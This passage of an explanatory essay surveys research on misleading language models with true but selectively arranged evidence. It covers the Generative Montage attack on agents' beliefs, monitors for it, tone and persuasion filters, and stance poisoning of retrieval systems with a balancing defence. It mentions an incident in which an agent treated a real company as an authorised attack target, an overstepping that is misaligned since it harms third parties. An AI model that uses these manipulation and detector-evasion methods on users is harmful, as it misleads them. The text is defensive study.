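News reports can have the same effect. In January 2015, gunmen attacked the Paris offices of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the attack began, and journalists later reported that he had died. Someone who reads both facts may infer that Merabet was the first victim, but his presence at the start doesn't show when he died. The gunmen killed journalists inside the building first, as Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lying with Truths*.

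### Implicature and coherence

Paul Grice, whose account of conversation McCornack built on, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, or conveys without saying. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* gives the example "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married." Listeners assume that the couple fell in love first, although the logical meaning of "and" is only that both things happened.

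Grice explained that listeners draw such inferences because they expect speakers to cooperate. In one of his examples, which Bottyan discusses, A remarks that Smith doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and B replies that Smith has been visiting New York a lot lately. A assumes the reply is relevant, and so takes B to mean that Smith might have a girlfriend in New York. If B knows that Smith goes there only for work, B has misled A with a true statement.

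This explanation suits the hospital memo, because its single author presumably had a reason for mentioning Northfield's diagnoses. It suits the reports about Merabet less well, because different people may have written them without any of them meaning to hint at the order of the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other problems with theories like Grice's, including that they predict too many implicatures and that speakers often have goals besides cooperation.

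Cohen and Kehler (2021), in *Conversational Eliciture*, describe inferences that they think implicature cannot explain. "The boss fired the employee who is always late" suggests that the lateness led to the firing. "The boss fired the employee who is from Philadelphia" has the same grammar but does not suggest a reason for the firing. Cohen and Kehler argue that readers make the connection because they look for coherence in a text, as they do when making sense of the world. On this account, readers can connect two reports even if nobody meant them to.

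Psychologists call the result of this process a situation model, a mental picture of events that includes their time, place, people, causes and goals. The reports about Merabet leave a gap in the timeline, and readers tend to fill it. This is usually helpful, since a text that spelled out every link would be tediously long. But the need for a coherent story can also affect how people judge evidence. In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story and base their verdict on that story.

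Language models make similar inferences. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) trained Llama 2 models on statements that one event came before another, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about cause. All the models inferred that the earlier event had caused the later one more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and larger models made this mistake more often. Further training could correct this.

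The order in which a text mentions events can also mislead models. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that models relied on this order to decide which events had caused which, even when the story gave effects before causes. They did not rely on it when they first extracted the causal links and then answered from those alone, but they did so again when the researchers showed them the story alongside the links.

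### Generative Montage

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether someone could produce such inferences deliberately. They define narrative overfitting as the error of treating a connection as established because it makes true fragments fit together. This can happen without an attacker. They cite an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent decided that a real company was part of an authorised cybersecurity exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network, but neither fact showed that anyone had authorised an attack on it.

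Hu and colleagues took their material from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations in which journalists had labelled rumours as true, false or unverified. The material covered six events: the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a hostage-taking in a Sydney café, the crash of a Germanwings plane, a shooting in Ottawa, the protests in Ferguson and a period when Vladimir Putin did not appear in public. They used 4,950 true or non-rumour items as raw material and 1,090 false or unverified rumours as targets.

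The procedure, Generative Montage, is named after the film technique of creating meaning by joining shots together. In the Kuleshov effect, for example, viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the images around it. GPT-4.1-mini filled three roles. A Writer selected true material and drafted an account that favoured the rumour, an Editor divided the draft into short posts and ordered them, and a Director checked the facts and requested revisions. None of them could present the rumour as established fact. The finished posts, about seven per feed for *Charlie Hebdo*, appeared under the names of different simulated users.

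Fourteen models then read the feeds as neutral analysts. Each model first reported its own conclusions without knowing the target rumour, and then judged whether the feed supported that rumour. Hu and colleagues ran this five times for each rumour and model. In the Merabet example, the model accepted in all five runs that Merabet was the first victim, and the report that Hu and colleagues quote had a confidence of 0.92. In the Sydney example, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model inferred that there were 13 hostages.

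Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. The commercial models averaged 74.4% and the open-weight ones 70.3%. The table compares several versions within each of three model families.

| Family | Acceptance of the rumours |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, from older to newer | 3: 91.5%; 3.5: 76.7%; 4.5: 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1, from smaller to larger | nano: 85.5%; mini: 72.7%; full: 65.9% |
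| Qwen2.5, from smaller to larger | 3B: 55.4%; 7B: 67.1%; 14B: 71.9% |

Prior belief in the rumours doesn't explain these rates. In a separate test on 158 distinct rumours, Qwen2.5-7B answered "true" in 57.2% of readings with the feed and 0.4% with an empty evidence section. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 89.0% and 5.5%.

Acceptance depended heavily on how the feeds were put together. On *Charlie Hebdo*, it was 77.0% with the full procedure, 69.7% without the Editor and 26.8% when one model did everything from a single prompt. These versions also differed in their instructions and number of model calls, so the 7-point drop without the Editor doesn't isolate the effect of order. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

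### Majority votes and a judging model

To test whether several analysts would catch a mistake that one analyst makes, Hu and colleagues counted a rumour as accepted only if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it. The acceptance rate was still 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the model family.

Voting helps only when each run is right more often than wrong. If each run had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, at least three of the five would accept it 84% of the time, so voting would increase the error. The actual rates stayed close to those of single runs, probably because repeated runs of a model tended to agree about a given rumour. All five had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence about whether the rumour was true.

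A judging model read the feed and all five reports, including their reasoning and confidence, and accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had accepted the rumours in 76.8% of runs as an analyst. The result shows that review by a susceptible model gives little protection, but a stronger judge might do better.

### Influence and evidential support

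To find out which posts affected the models' judgments, Hu and colleagues turned to six open-weight models whose answer probabilities they could read directly. They defined two quantities:

belief margin = ln(probability of "true" ÷ probability of "false")

belief pull of a post = belief margin with only that post − belief margin with no posts

They then took 223 misleading feeds about 37 rumours and deleted from each either the post with the strongest pull or, for comparison, a random other post. Deleting the strongest post lowered the belief margin by an average of 2.73 nats more than deleting a random one, which divides the odds by a further 15. This difference ranged from 0.08 to 7.71 nats across models. Deleting the strongest post overturned a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post.

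This is good evidence that individual posts influence the verdict on a whole feed. But the models had initially answered "true" for about 60% of the feeds, so roughly three-quarters of those verdicts stayed the same after the strongest post was removed. When Hu and colleagues inserted these strongest posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting, the belief margin rose by an average of only 0.08 nats, which chance could explain. A post's influence therefore seems to depend heavily on the posts around it.

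Hu and colleagues also noticed that the pulls of individual posts varied more within misleading feeds than within ordinary ones. This variation looked like a possible way to detect manipulation. It distinguished the two kinds of feed with an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that a random misleading feed had a 72% chance of showing more variation than a random ordinary one.

To test it, Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every relation between events. If one fragment states that A came before B and another that B came before C, together they establish that A came before C. If the fragments state only that A and B each came before C, they don't establish whether A or B came first. The researchers used the same procedure to write narratives from fragments that support a conclusion and from fragments that don't.

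The pattern no longer identified the misleading narratives. Using variation in the pulls to separate misleading narratives from supported ones gave AUROCs of 0.28, 0.41 and 0.51 in three models, so the supported narratives varied about as much or more. A threshold that flagged 10% of feeds made of short, plain fragments also flagged 81% to 100% of the supported narratives.

Belief pull measures how much a statement changes a reader's belief in a claim, which can differ from how well the statement supports that claim. Deleting a post about Merabet's presence at the start of the attack might change a model's answer about who died first. Deleting a coroner's report on the order of the deaths might change it just as much, but the model would have been right to rely on that report. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether the claim could still be false if the statement were true.

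Hu and colleagues count a claim as either supported or unsupported, which is stricter than the likelihood ratios a Bayesian reader would use. Merabet's early presence could reasonably make a reader slightly more confident that Merabet died first. The models had to choose between "true" and "false", and one that assigned a rumour a 60% probability might have chosen "true". The acceptance rates therefore show that models accepted claims the posts hadn't established, but not how far their confidence exceeded what the posts justified.

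### The Grounded Monitor

Hu and colleagues built a safeguard, the Grounded Monitor, that checks whether a feed supports a specific claim, such as "The airport has closed", instead of checking for influence. It works in four steps.

1. GPT-4.1-mini gives each post one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | If accurate, the post alone makes the claim certain | An official notice announces the closure |
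| Abductive | The post makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it | Passengers are stranded in a crowded terminal |
| Undermines | The post is evidence against the claim | A flight has just taken off |
| Irrelevant | The post has no bearing on the claim | Parking fees will rise next month |

2. The monitor calculates salience, a measure of how strongly the feed promotes the claim. It adds the numbers of grounds and abductive posts, subtracts the undermining ones and divides by half the number of posts, rounded up. It then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

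salience = (grounds + abductive − undermines) ÷ ⌈posts ÷ 2⌉

3. It sets the abductive posts aside and checks whether any grounds post remains. This is the single-post support test.
4. It raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and no grounds post remains.

A feed with four abductive posts, one undermining post and two irrelevant posts has a salience of (0 + 4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the alarm goes off. If the official notice replaced one of the irrelevant posts, salience would rise to 1 but the alarm would not go off. After an alarm, the analyst still reads the whole feed, but first sees a warning that no post establishes the claim.

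The monitor raised an alarm for 91.1% of 158 misleading feeds and 4.4% of 158 comparison feeds. But the comparison feeds were random non-rumour posts from the same events, in chronological order, and had little to do with the claim being checked. Their average salience was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the misleading feeds, so the two groups were easy to separate.

A harder test used 80 feeds that the same procedure had built to promote true claims. Their average salience was 0.89, almost the same as for the rumours. The monitor found a grounds post in 38.8% of them, compared with 6.3% of the rumour feeds. It found none in the other 61% of the feeds for true claims, and given their high salience, most of those would probably have set off the alarm.

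The single-post test makes some of these failures unavoidable. The figures of 90% and 92% together establish that the scanner detects fewer cases than the hospital's present examination, but neither does so alone. The monitor would label both as abductive and warn against a sound conclusion. Hu and colleagues give the example of inferring a plane's rapid descent from altitude readings taken at different times. Only eight of their 80 true claims needed this kind of interpretation, and the monitor found a grounds post for two of them. It found one for only 40.3% of the simpler claims, so combining posts isn't its only difficulty.

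The warning did improve the models' decisions as scored by Hu and colleagues, who counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points in four models with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with feeds regenerated using fictional names.

However, models could answer "uncertain" only in the monitored condition, and that answer counted as correct for every rumour. Some or even most of the gains may therefore come from the extra option. Rumours made up 158 of the 238 claims, so a model that accepted no claims would score 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names and lower on the original feeds. Offering "uncertain" in both conditions would show how much the warning contributed.

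### How far the results apply

Many of the rumours may not have been false. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) reports 402 false and 688 unverified conversations in PHEME for these six events, which together match the total of 1,090. For Ferguson, 266 of the 274 were unverified. One of those rumours was that the police were running a smear campaign against Michael Brown, the teenager whose killing by an officer had led to the protests. A model that accepts an unverified rumour believes more than its evidence supports, but the rumour may still be true.

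There were also fewer than 1,090 distinct claims, because PHEME counts conversations and many of them repeat the same rumour. Hu and colleagues' deduplicated list has 158, and the acceptance rates seem to come from a set of about that size. For Putin's disappearance, ten of the 14 models have rates that are multiples of 1/30, which fits five runs on each of six rumours much better than five runs on each of 126. The high rates are too consistent across models to be an accident, but the differences between events are less certain than they appear.

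The feeds were also simpler than real ones. The analysts saw only posts chosen to promote the rumour and could not search for more. *Lying with Truths*, an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that its simulation left out platform algorithms and the people who would post objections. Hu and colleagues also did not remove evaluative language from the posts. The Director checked facts, and the feed about Merabet mentioned the sympathetic hashtag #JeSuisAhmed, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the posts were worded neutrally.

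Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the study, was also the least susceptible, but a second study from the same group makes it less likely that the problem is disappearing. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used real images with accurate captions to promote 544 claims that the source videos contradicted. For example, a feed that showed residents waiting and a rescue boat leaving, but left out the evacuation in between, could suggest that rescuers had abandoned the residents. The table shows how often four of the 12 models accepted the false claims.

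| Model | No images | Frames from the whole video, in order | Selected and arranged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.4% | 8.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 7.4% | 79.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the Twitter experiment because the claims were false, the models were recent and the comparison with the whole video shows what selection and arrangement added. It is less direct evidence about text. In a test of GPT-5.6 Luna on 38 cases, acceptance was 72.1% with only the images, 63.7% with the full feed and 41.6% with only the captions. Replacing the attackers' captions in the full feed with neutral descriptions lowered acceptance only to 61.1%, so their wording contributed little.

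When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked these feeds for manipulation one image at a time, with or without captions, its AUROC was 0.51, almost the same as guessing. When it saw the whole sequence, its AUROC rose to 0.63, but it caught only 21.4% of the misleading feeds and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the others.

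## How much influence comes from tone, and what tone filters can remove

In *VisualMontage*, replacing the attackers' captions with neutral ones hardly reduced acceptance of the false claims, but images did most of the persuading there. Measuring the influence of tone in ordinary text takes two comparisons, one that changes the wording and keeps the facts, and one that changes the facts and keeps the wording plain. For the hospital memo, this would take three versions:

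| Version | Findings | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five for the scanner, one against | Enthusiastic |
| B | Five for the scanner, one against | Neutral |
| C | Five for the scanner, five against | Neutral |

Suppose an AI assistant puts the chance that the scanner is worth buying at 95% after reading A, 90% after B and 50% after C. Tone then accounts for the 5-point difference between A and B, and the choice of facts for the 40-point difference between B and C. A filter that works on tone can turn A into B, which removes the 5 points but leaves the 40.

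Most studies test only changes in wording or only changes in content. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested both, with an AI agent trained to search for evidence. When an edit only paraphrased the evidence, the agent kept the right answer 92.21% of the time. When an edit changed what the evidence supported, it responded correctly 69.36% of the time. In one example, the edit deleted the sentence giving a museum founder's birthplace. The agent noticed that the birthplace was missing, but a comparison agent named the city anyway. The paraphrases were ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle loaded prose.

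### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

In an early study of wording, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs in the version for LLaMA-2 Chat, one of their models. A model read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and answered from those alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

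Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Making a paragraph sound more objective or adding scientific references left its win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. The win rate rose substantially when the paragraph opened with a sentence saying that it was about the question. The models seemed to rely on relevance and largely ignore neutral tone, which people treat as a sign of credibility.

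The study tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude Instant. The rewrite for objectivity also changed whole paragraphs, so it may have removed facts along with tone.

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite edit, adding persuasive wording to plain claims. The claims came from FEVER and the longer, more detailed FEVEROUS, two collections of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. A small language model rewrote each claim with 15 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to popularity. Fact-checking models then judged each version true or false, either from the claim alone or with the correct evidence.

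When the main fact-checker had the evidence, its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 76.4% on FEVER and from 89.4% to 72.6% on FEVEROUS. Neutral paraphrases lowered it only to 91.2% and 88.2%. Most of the errors were rejections of true claims, which wouldn't help someone spread a falsehood. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the checker could only answer "true" or "false" even when a rewrite added a detail the evidence didn't support, such as everyone celebrating an event.

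The table shows the errors that would help a deceiver. Each figure is the share of false claims that the checker first rejected but accepted after the rewrite.

| Technique | Claim alone, FEVER / FEVEROUS | With evidence, FEVER / FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | 73% / 65% | 38% / 15% |
| Repetition | 33% / 25% | 25% / 10% |
| Slogan | 74% / 66% | 7% / 18% |
| Appeal to popularity | 30% / 45% | 5% / 6% |
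| Loaded language | 27% / 31% | 4% / 3% |
| Name-calling | 12% / 11% | 2% / 3% |

A tone filter can most easily remove loaded language and name-calling, but these did almost no damage once the checker had evidence. Obfuscation did the most damage, and it often contains no evaluative words. For example, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months", and "Thanksgiving" became "holiday season". A tone filter would leave both phrases unchanged. Obfuscating claims also reduced the share of the correct evidence in the top five search results by 44 to 54 percentage points, depending on the search method.

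Vague wording also changes what a claim says, so this experiment doesn't hold the facts completely fixed. An attacker who could try every technique on a claim and keep the most damaging one got much better results than those in the table. Even when the checker had evidence, that attacker got 76% of the false claims in FEVER and 43% of those in FEVEROUS past it.

Users' own statements can also sway a model. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways. For example, a user might tell the model that London is the capital of France, then ask about the capital. The researchers analysed 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using only facts that each model knew. Their measure was

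context-following rate = answers that follow the user ÷ (answers that follow the user + answers that follow the model's own knowledge)

Emotional appeals and formal wording both ranked as significantly more persuasive than average. An editor who replaced the emotional "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!" with the formal "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" would still be using one of the more persuasive kinds of wording.

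Commands such as "Remember that…" and appeals to authority also ranked high, while hedged statements and reports of someone else's belief ranked low. Some of this is sensible, since "my brother believes" gives a model less reason to accept a claim than an encyclopedia does. The ranking is averaged across models, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. The sentences also came from templates and stated obvious falsehoods, and larger models in two of the three families were less susceptible to them.

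Other experiments suggest that tone may have more influence. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested spin, which means presenting medical results as more favourable than the data justify. Language models read summaries of the same cancer trials with and without spin, and the spin influenced them more than it influenced clinicians and medical researchers. The models could identify spin when asked, but still passed it on when they rewrote the summaries for lay readers. Spin can include the choice of which results to stress, so this was not a test of tone alone. In FRAGILE, loaded retellings of dilemmas also changed small models' decisions much more often than paraphrases did.

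Tone probably matters most when a model has little to check the text against. Moral dilemmas have no reference answer, and loaded language misled the fact-checkers much more easily when they saw only the claim. An assistant that retrieves one memo about the scanner also has little to check it against.

### Factual claims and human readers

People also respond strongly to facts, or to claims that look like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight prompts. Seven described a strategy, such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values, and the eighth only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

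Prompting the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective approach. It moved opinion by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Prompting it to appeal to moral values moved opinion less than the basic prompt did. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

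The researchers assigned prompts at random, but not the number of claims. A prompt that produces more claims may also produce better arguments, so the 0.30 points may not be entirely due to the claims. When one version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But instructing a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product.

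A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI systems used fewer hedges than the people did, and fewer boosters and maximisers (words such as "definitely" and "completely"). Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's persuasive advantage, so confident wording doesn't explain it.

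The number of claims explains the AI's persuasiveness much better. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against it. The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, but across all the conversations, persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. This is discouraging for an editor trying to weaken a persuasive text, because rewriting it in neutral prose normally keeps every claim.

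### Detecting persuasive wording

A tone filter first has to find the wording to act on. Many classifiers do this with a list of 23 persuasion techniques, including loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe a tool that offers journalists such a classifier as part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The table gives F1 scores for three of the tool's classifiers, on the same 0-to-100 scale as the AbsenceBench scores. A macro score weights all categories equally, while a micro score pools all the decisions, so common categories count for more.

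| What the classifier detects | F1 |
|---|---|
| 23 persuasion techniques, nine languages | 23.7 macro, 41.8 micro |
| Objective reporting, opinion or satire, nine languages | 49.2 macro, 56.7 micro |
| Subjective sentences, English | 78 |

Judging whether a sentence is subjective is evidently much easier than naming the technique it uses. Some techniques are also much easier to detect than others. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on the same kinds of techniques in synthetic texts. Appeals to authority and fear were easy to find, but several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings, which distract the reader with an irrelevant point. A red herring can consist entirely of plain, true statements, and recognising one requires knowing what the reader needs to find out.

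A writer can also hide persuasion deliberately. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts in six languages. Four models started from persuasive passages that people had written in news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates. The models paraphrased each passage, rewrote it to persuade more subtly or more strongly, or wrote a new text from a one-sentence summary. Four models then judged whether texts were persuasive. The table compares their average F1 on the English AI-written texts with their F1 on the human originals.

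| AI-written version | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.67% |
| Subtler persuasion | −20.42% |
| Stronger persuasion | +5.33% |
| New text from a summary | +9.75% |

The same pattern appeared in the other five languages. Detectors are therefore best at catching overt persuasion, and a single instruction to make the text subtle makes it considerably harder for them to detect. The study didn't measure whether the subtle versions changed anyone's mind, and missing them matters less if they persuade less. But when trained annotators checked 400 of the generated texts, nearly all passed on the criteria concerning persuasion, so people looking for persuasion could probably still recognise it in the subtle versions. The detectors included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current models may do better.

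### Filters on training data

Developers can apply the same kind of detector to training data, then discard or rewrite whatever it flags. Because most documents are harmless, the detector can flag more harmless documents than propaganda. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 documents are propaganda, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 propaganda documents and 95 others. Those others could include patients' angry accounts of a faulty scanner, which contain information as well as emotion.

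A tone filter also judges each document separately. If the training data contained a thousand plain reports of hospitals where the scanner worked and ten of hospitals where it didn't, all of them could pass, even if the scanner had actually failed at as many hospitals as it worked in. Rewriting has the same limitation. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, most of the planted claims favouring a company survived rewriting. More generally, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some influences in training data survive both filtering and paraphrase.

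### The hospital memo after neutral rewriting

A system can rewrite a loaded document instead of discarding it. One model in Volkova and colleagues' system receives a text and a list of the persuasion techniques found in it, then rewrites the text to correct them. Its instructions require that the new version "retains all of the same information as the original text". This rule is sensible because a rewriter that dropped facts could create a slant of its own, but it also means that the rewriter must keep the original writer's selection of facts.

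Suppose such a system works perfectly on the enthusiast's first memo to the hospital board. The result would be the edited memo.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words of praise | "remarkable", "impressive", "forward-looking", "modest" | None |
| Loaded comparisons and verbs | "a mere 4 minutes", "outdated", "drags on", "master", "just one day", "plunged" | Plain equivalents |
| Urgency | "We cannot afford to wait" | None |
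| Findings | Five for, one against | Five for, one against |
| Missing findings | Four, all against | The same four |
| Price | Last of the six findings | Last of the six findings |
| Accuracy | Cases caught, without cases missed | Cases detected, without cases missed |
| Northfield | The purchase, then the fall in late diagnoses | The purchase, then the fall in late diagnoses |
| Odds for a reader who takes the findings at face value | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

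The filter improves the first three rows. Without the last line about waiting, for example, a board might be more willing to postpone the vote and ask for more information. But the filter changes nothing in the other six. The usual remedy for equivalence framing is to state the missed cases too, which requires more than removing evaluative words.

A classifier of persuasion techniques might still flag one sentence in the edited memo, "Three nearby hospitals have bought it", as an appeal to popularity. If the system deleted that sentence, the odds would fall from 16:1 to 8:1, and the reader's confidence from 94% to 89%. The board would lose a true and possibly useful fact, and the memo would still omit the four findings.

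Neutral rewriting could also help a slanted text pass later checks. To produce the subtle texts in Persuaficial, Modzelewski and colleagues asked models to make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect" while keeping the content and meaning the same. A neutral rewriter does something close to this to the enthusiast's memo, although its purpose is to protect the reader. A system that rewrites documents before checking them for persuasion may therefore remove the evidence its detector needs.

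### Whether a neutral rewrite is more credible

Loaded wording can be a useful warning. A board member who reads that the scanner is "a remarkable advance" has reason to wonder what the memo leaves out. Suppose half the board recognises the original memo as advocacy and stays at 50%, while the other half takes the findings at face value and reaches 94%. The average is 72%. If only one member in ten recognises the memo as advocacy once the praise is removed, the average rises to about 90%, making the edited memo more persuasive. The effect would be smaller, or reversed, if the praise itself had won over many members.

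To test the effect of tone directly, researchers would give people the same slanted facts in loaded and neutral wording, then ask how credible they found the text and what they concluded from it. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) has part of this design. Its participants rated the credibility of short news texts from 1 to 7, and the neutral versions were written like news agency reports, without adjectives. But the other versions openly took a side, so they differed from the neutral ones in stance as well as tone.

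The closest evidence comes from *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), which had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times, each time seeing only the previous version. The emotion in the text weakened along the way. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but saw less balance in them and remembered fewer facts.

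This fits the worry about neutral rewriting, but it doesn't establish that neutral tone caused the higher ratings. The relays also removed much of the content. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept on average 8.8 of the 26 details that the researchers tracked. Another text gave three perspectives on data privacy, and on average fewer than one survived. Readers may instead have trusted the final versions because they were short and tidy.

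The same study suggests that automatic rewriting can make careful texts too confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to extremely assertive, and all ten converged on moderate confidence. A tone filter should calm the assertive versions, but the hedged versions also became more assertive, and in the news article about half of the hedges disappeared after a single relay. If a cautious doctor wrote that the scanner "may" reduce late diagnoses, the board could receive a rewritten version stating that it does. The model was told to pass on what was important, so a system told to keep every qualification might do better.

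The evidence is mixed for language models as readers. Rewriting paragraphs to be objective gave them no advantage in ConflictingQA, but formal wording was among the more persuasive kinds of wording in the study by Du and colleagues. A system could reduce the risk for either kind of reader by attaching a note to the neutral version, saying that the original praised the scanner and urged the board to act quickly, so that the reader keeps the warning the original wording gave.

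## Balancing retrieved documents by the side they support

Neutral rewriting can't supply the four findings that the enthusiast's memo leaves out. Another document in the hospital's store may contain them, so a system could change which documents the model reads. Yang and colleagues built a defence that does this by giving the model equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents. It only works if the system can tell which side each document supports.

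### Stance poisoning

Yang and colleagues define stance poisoning as adding factually correct but one-sided documents to a collection so that a RAG system's answers favour that side. Unlike the selective-fact mode of BadRAG, stance poisoning needs no trigger.

To measure the lean, they had GPT-5 mini label each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels:

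stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all labelled answers

The score excludes refusals and blocked answers. It is +1 if every remaining answer supported the proposal and −1 if every remaining answer opposed it.

The test used 210 controversial questions on 42 topics from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public debates. For each topic, Yang and colleagues planted two to seven documents, all supporting the same side, in a collection of more than 50,000. A language model wrote the planted documents from ProCon's material. Two people checked 252 of the 588 and judged them all well sourced and clearly one-sided. The table shows the scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with no defence.

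| Planted documents per topic | Average share of the topic's ProCon documents | Score with supporting documents planted | Score with opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With nothing planted, the score was +0.043. The rise to +0.373 is equivalent to about 69 of the 210 answers changing from neutral to supporting, or half as many changing from opposing to supporting. The evidence is weakest for two supporting documents per topic, where the score was +0.115, not far above +0.043.

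Four other models, tested only at 18.9%, also shifted. Their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supporting documents planted. With opposing documents planted, three scored between −0.314 and −0.424, but Gemma 4 scored only −0.095.

The planted documents made up a larger share of what the model read than 18.9% suggests. Of the five documents it received per question, an average of 1.7 were planted in the supporting test and 1.4 in the opposing test. The prompt also told the model to answer only from those documents and not to call them insufficient. An assistant that could draw on its own knowledge, or say that one side seemed to be missing, might shift less.

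### How the defence works

The defence is middleware, meaning software that sits between the retriever and the model. It works in three steps.

1. A classifier labels the top 20 documents from the search as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. A fixed quota selects two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, taking the highest-ranked of each. If the top 20 don't contain enough of one kind, the system looks further down, to rank 50. If it still can't fill the quota, it fills the remaining places with the next documents in rank order, whatever their labels.
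3. An addition to the prompt warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced and tells it to "weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly".

The classifier started as a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Stance detection can use the same three answers. A document that implies "The hospital should buy the scanner" supports the purchase, one that contradicts the sentence opposes the purchase, and one that does neither is neutral.

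Yang and colleagues trained the classifier further on 1,898 documents with known stances and tested it on topics it had not seen. It labelled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly. Its F1 score was 0.97 for neutral documents and about 0.85 for each side, and in most of its errors it confused supporting documents with opposing ones.

### Results

The next table compares ways of choosing the five documents when the planted share was 18.9%. Diversity reranking is a standard method for avoiding repetitive search results. It picks documents one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

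λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already picked

where λ was 0.5.

| Documents given to the model | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Diversity reranking | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Fixed quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
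| Fixed quota, with the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

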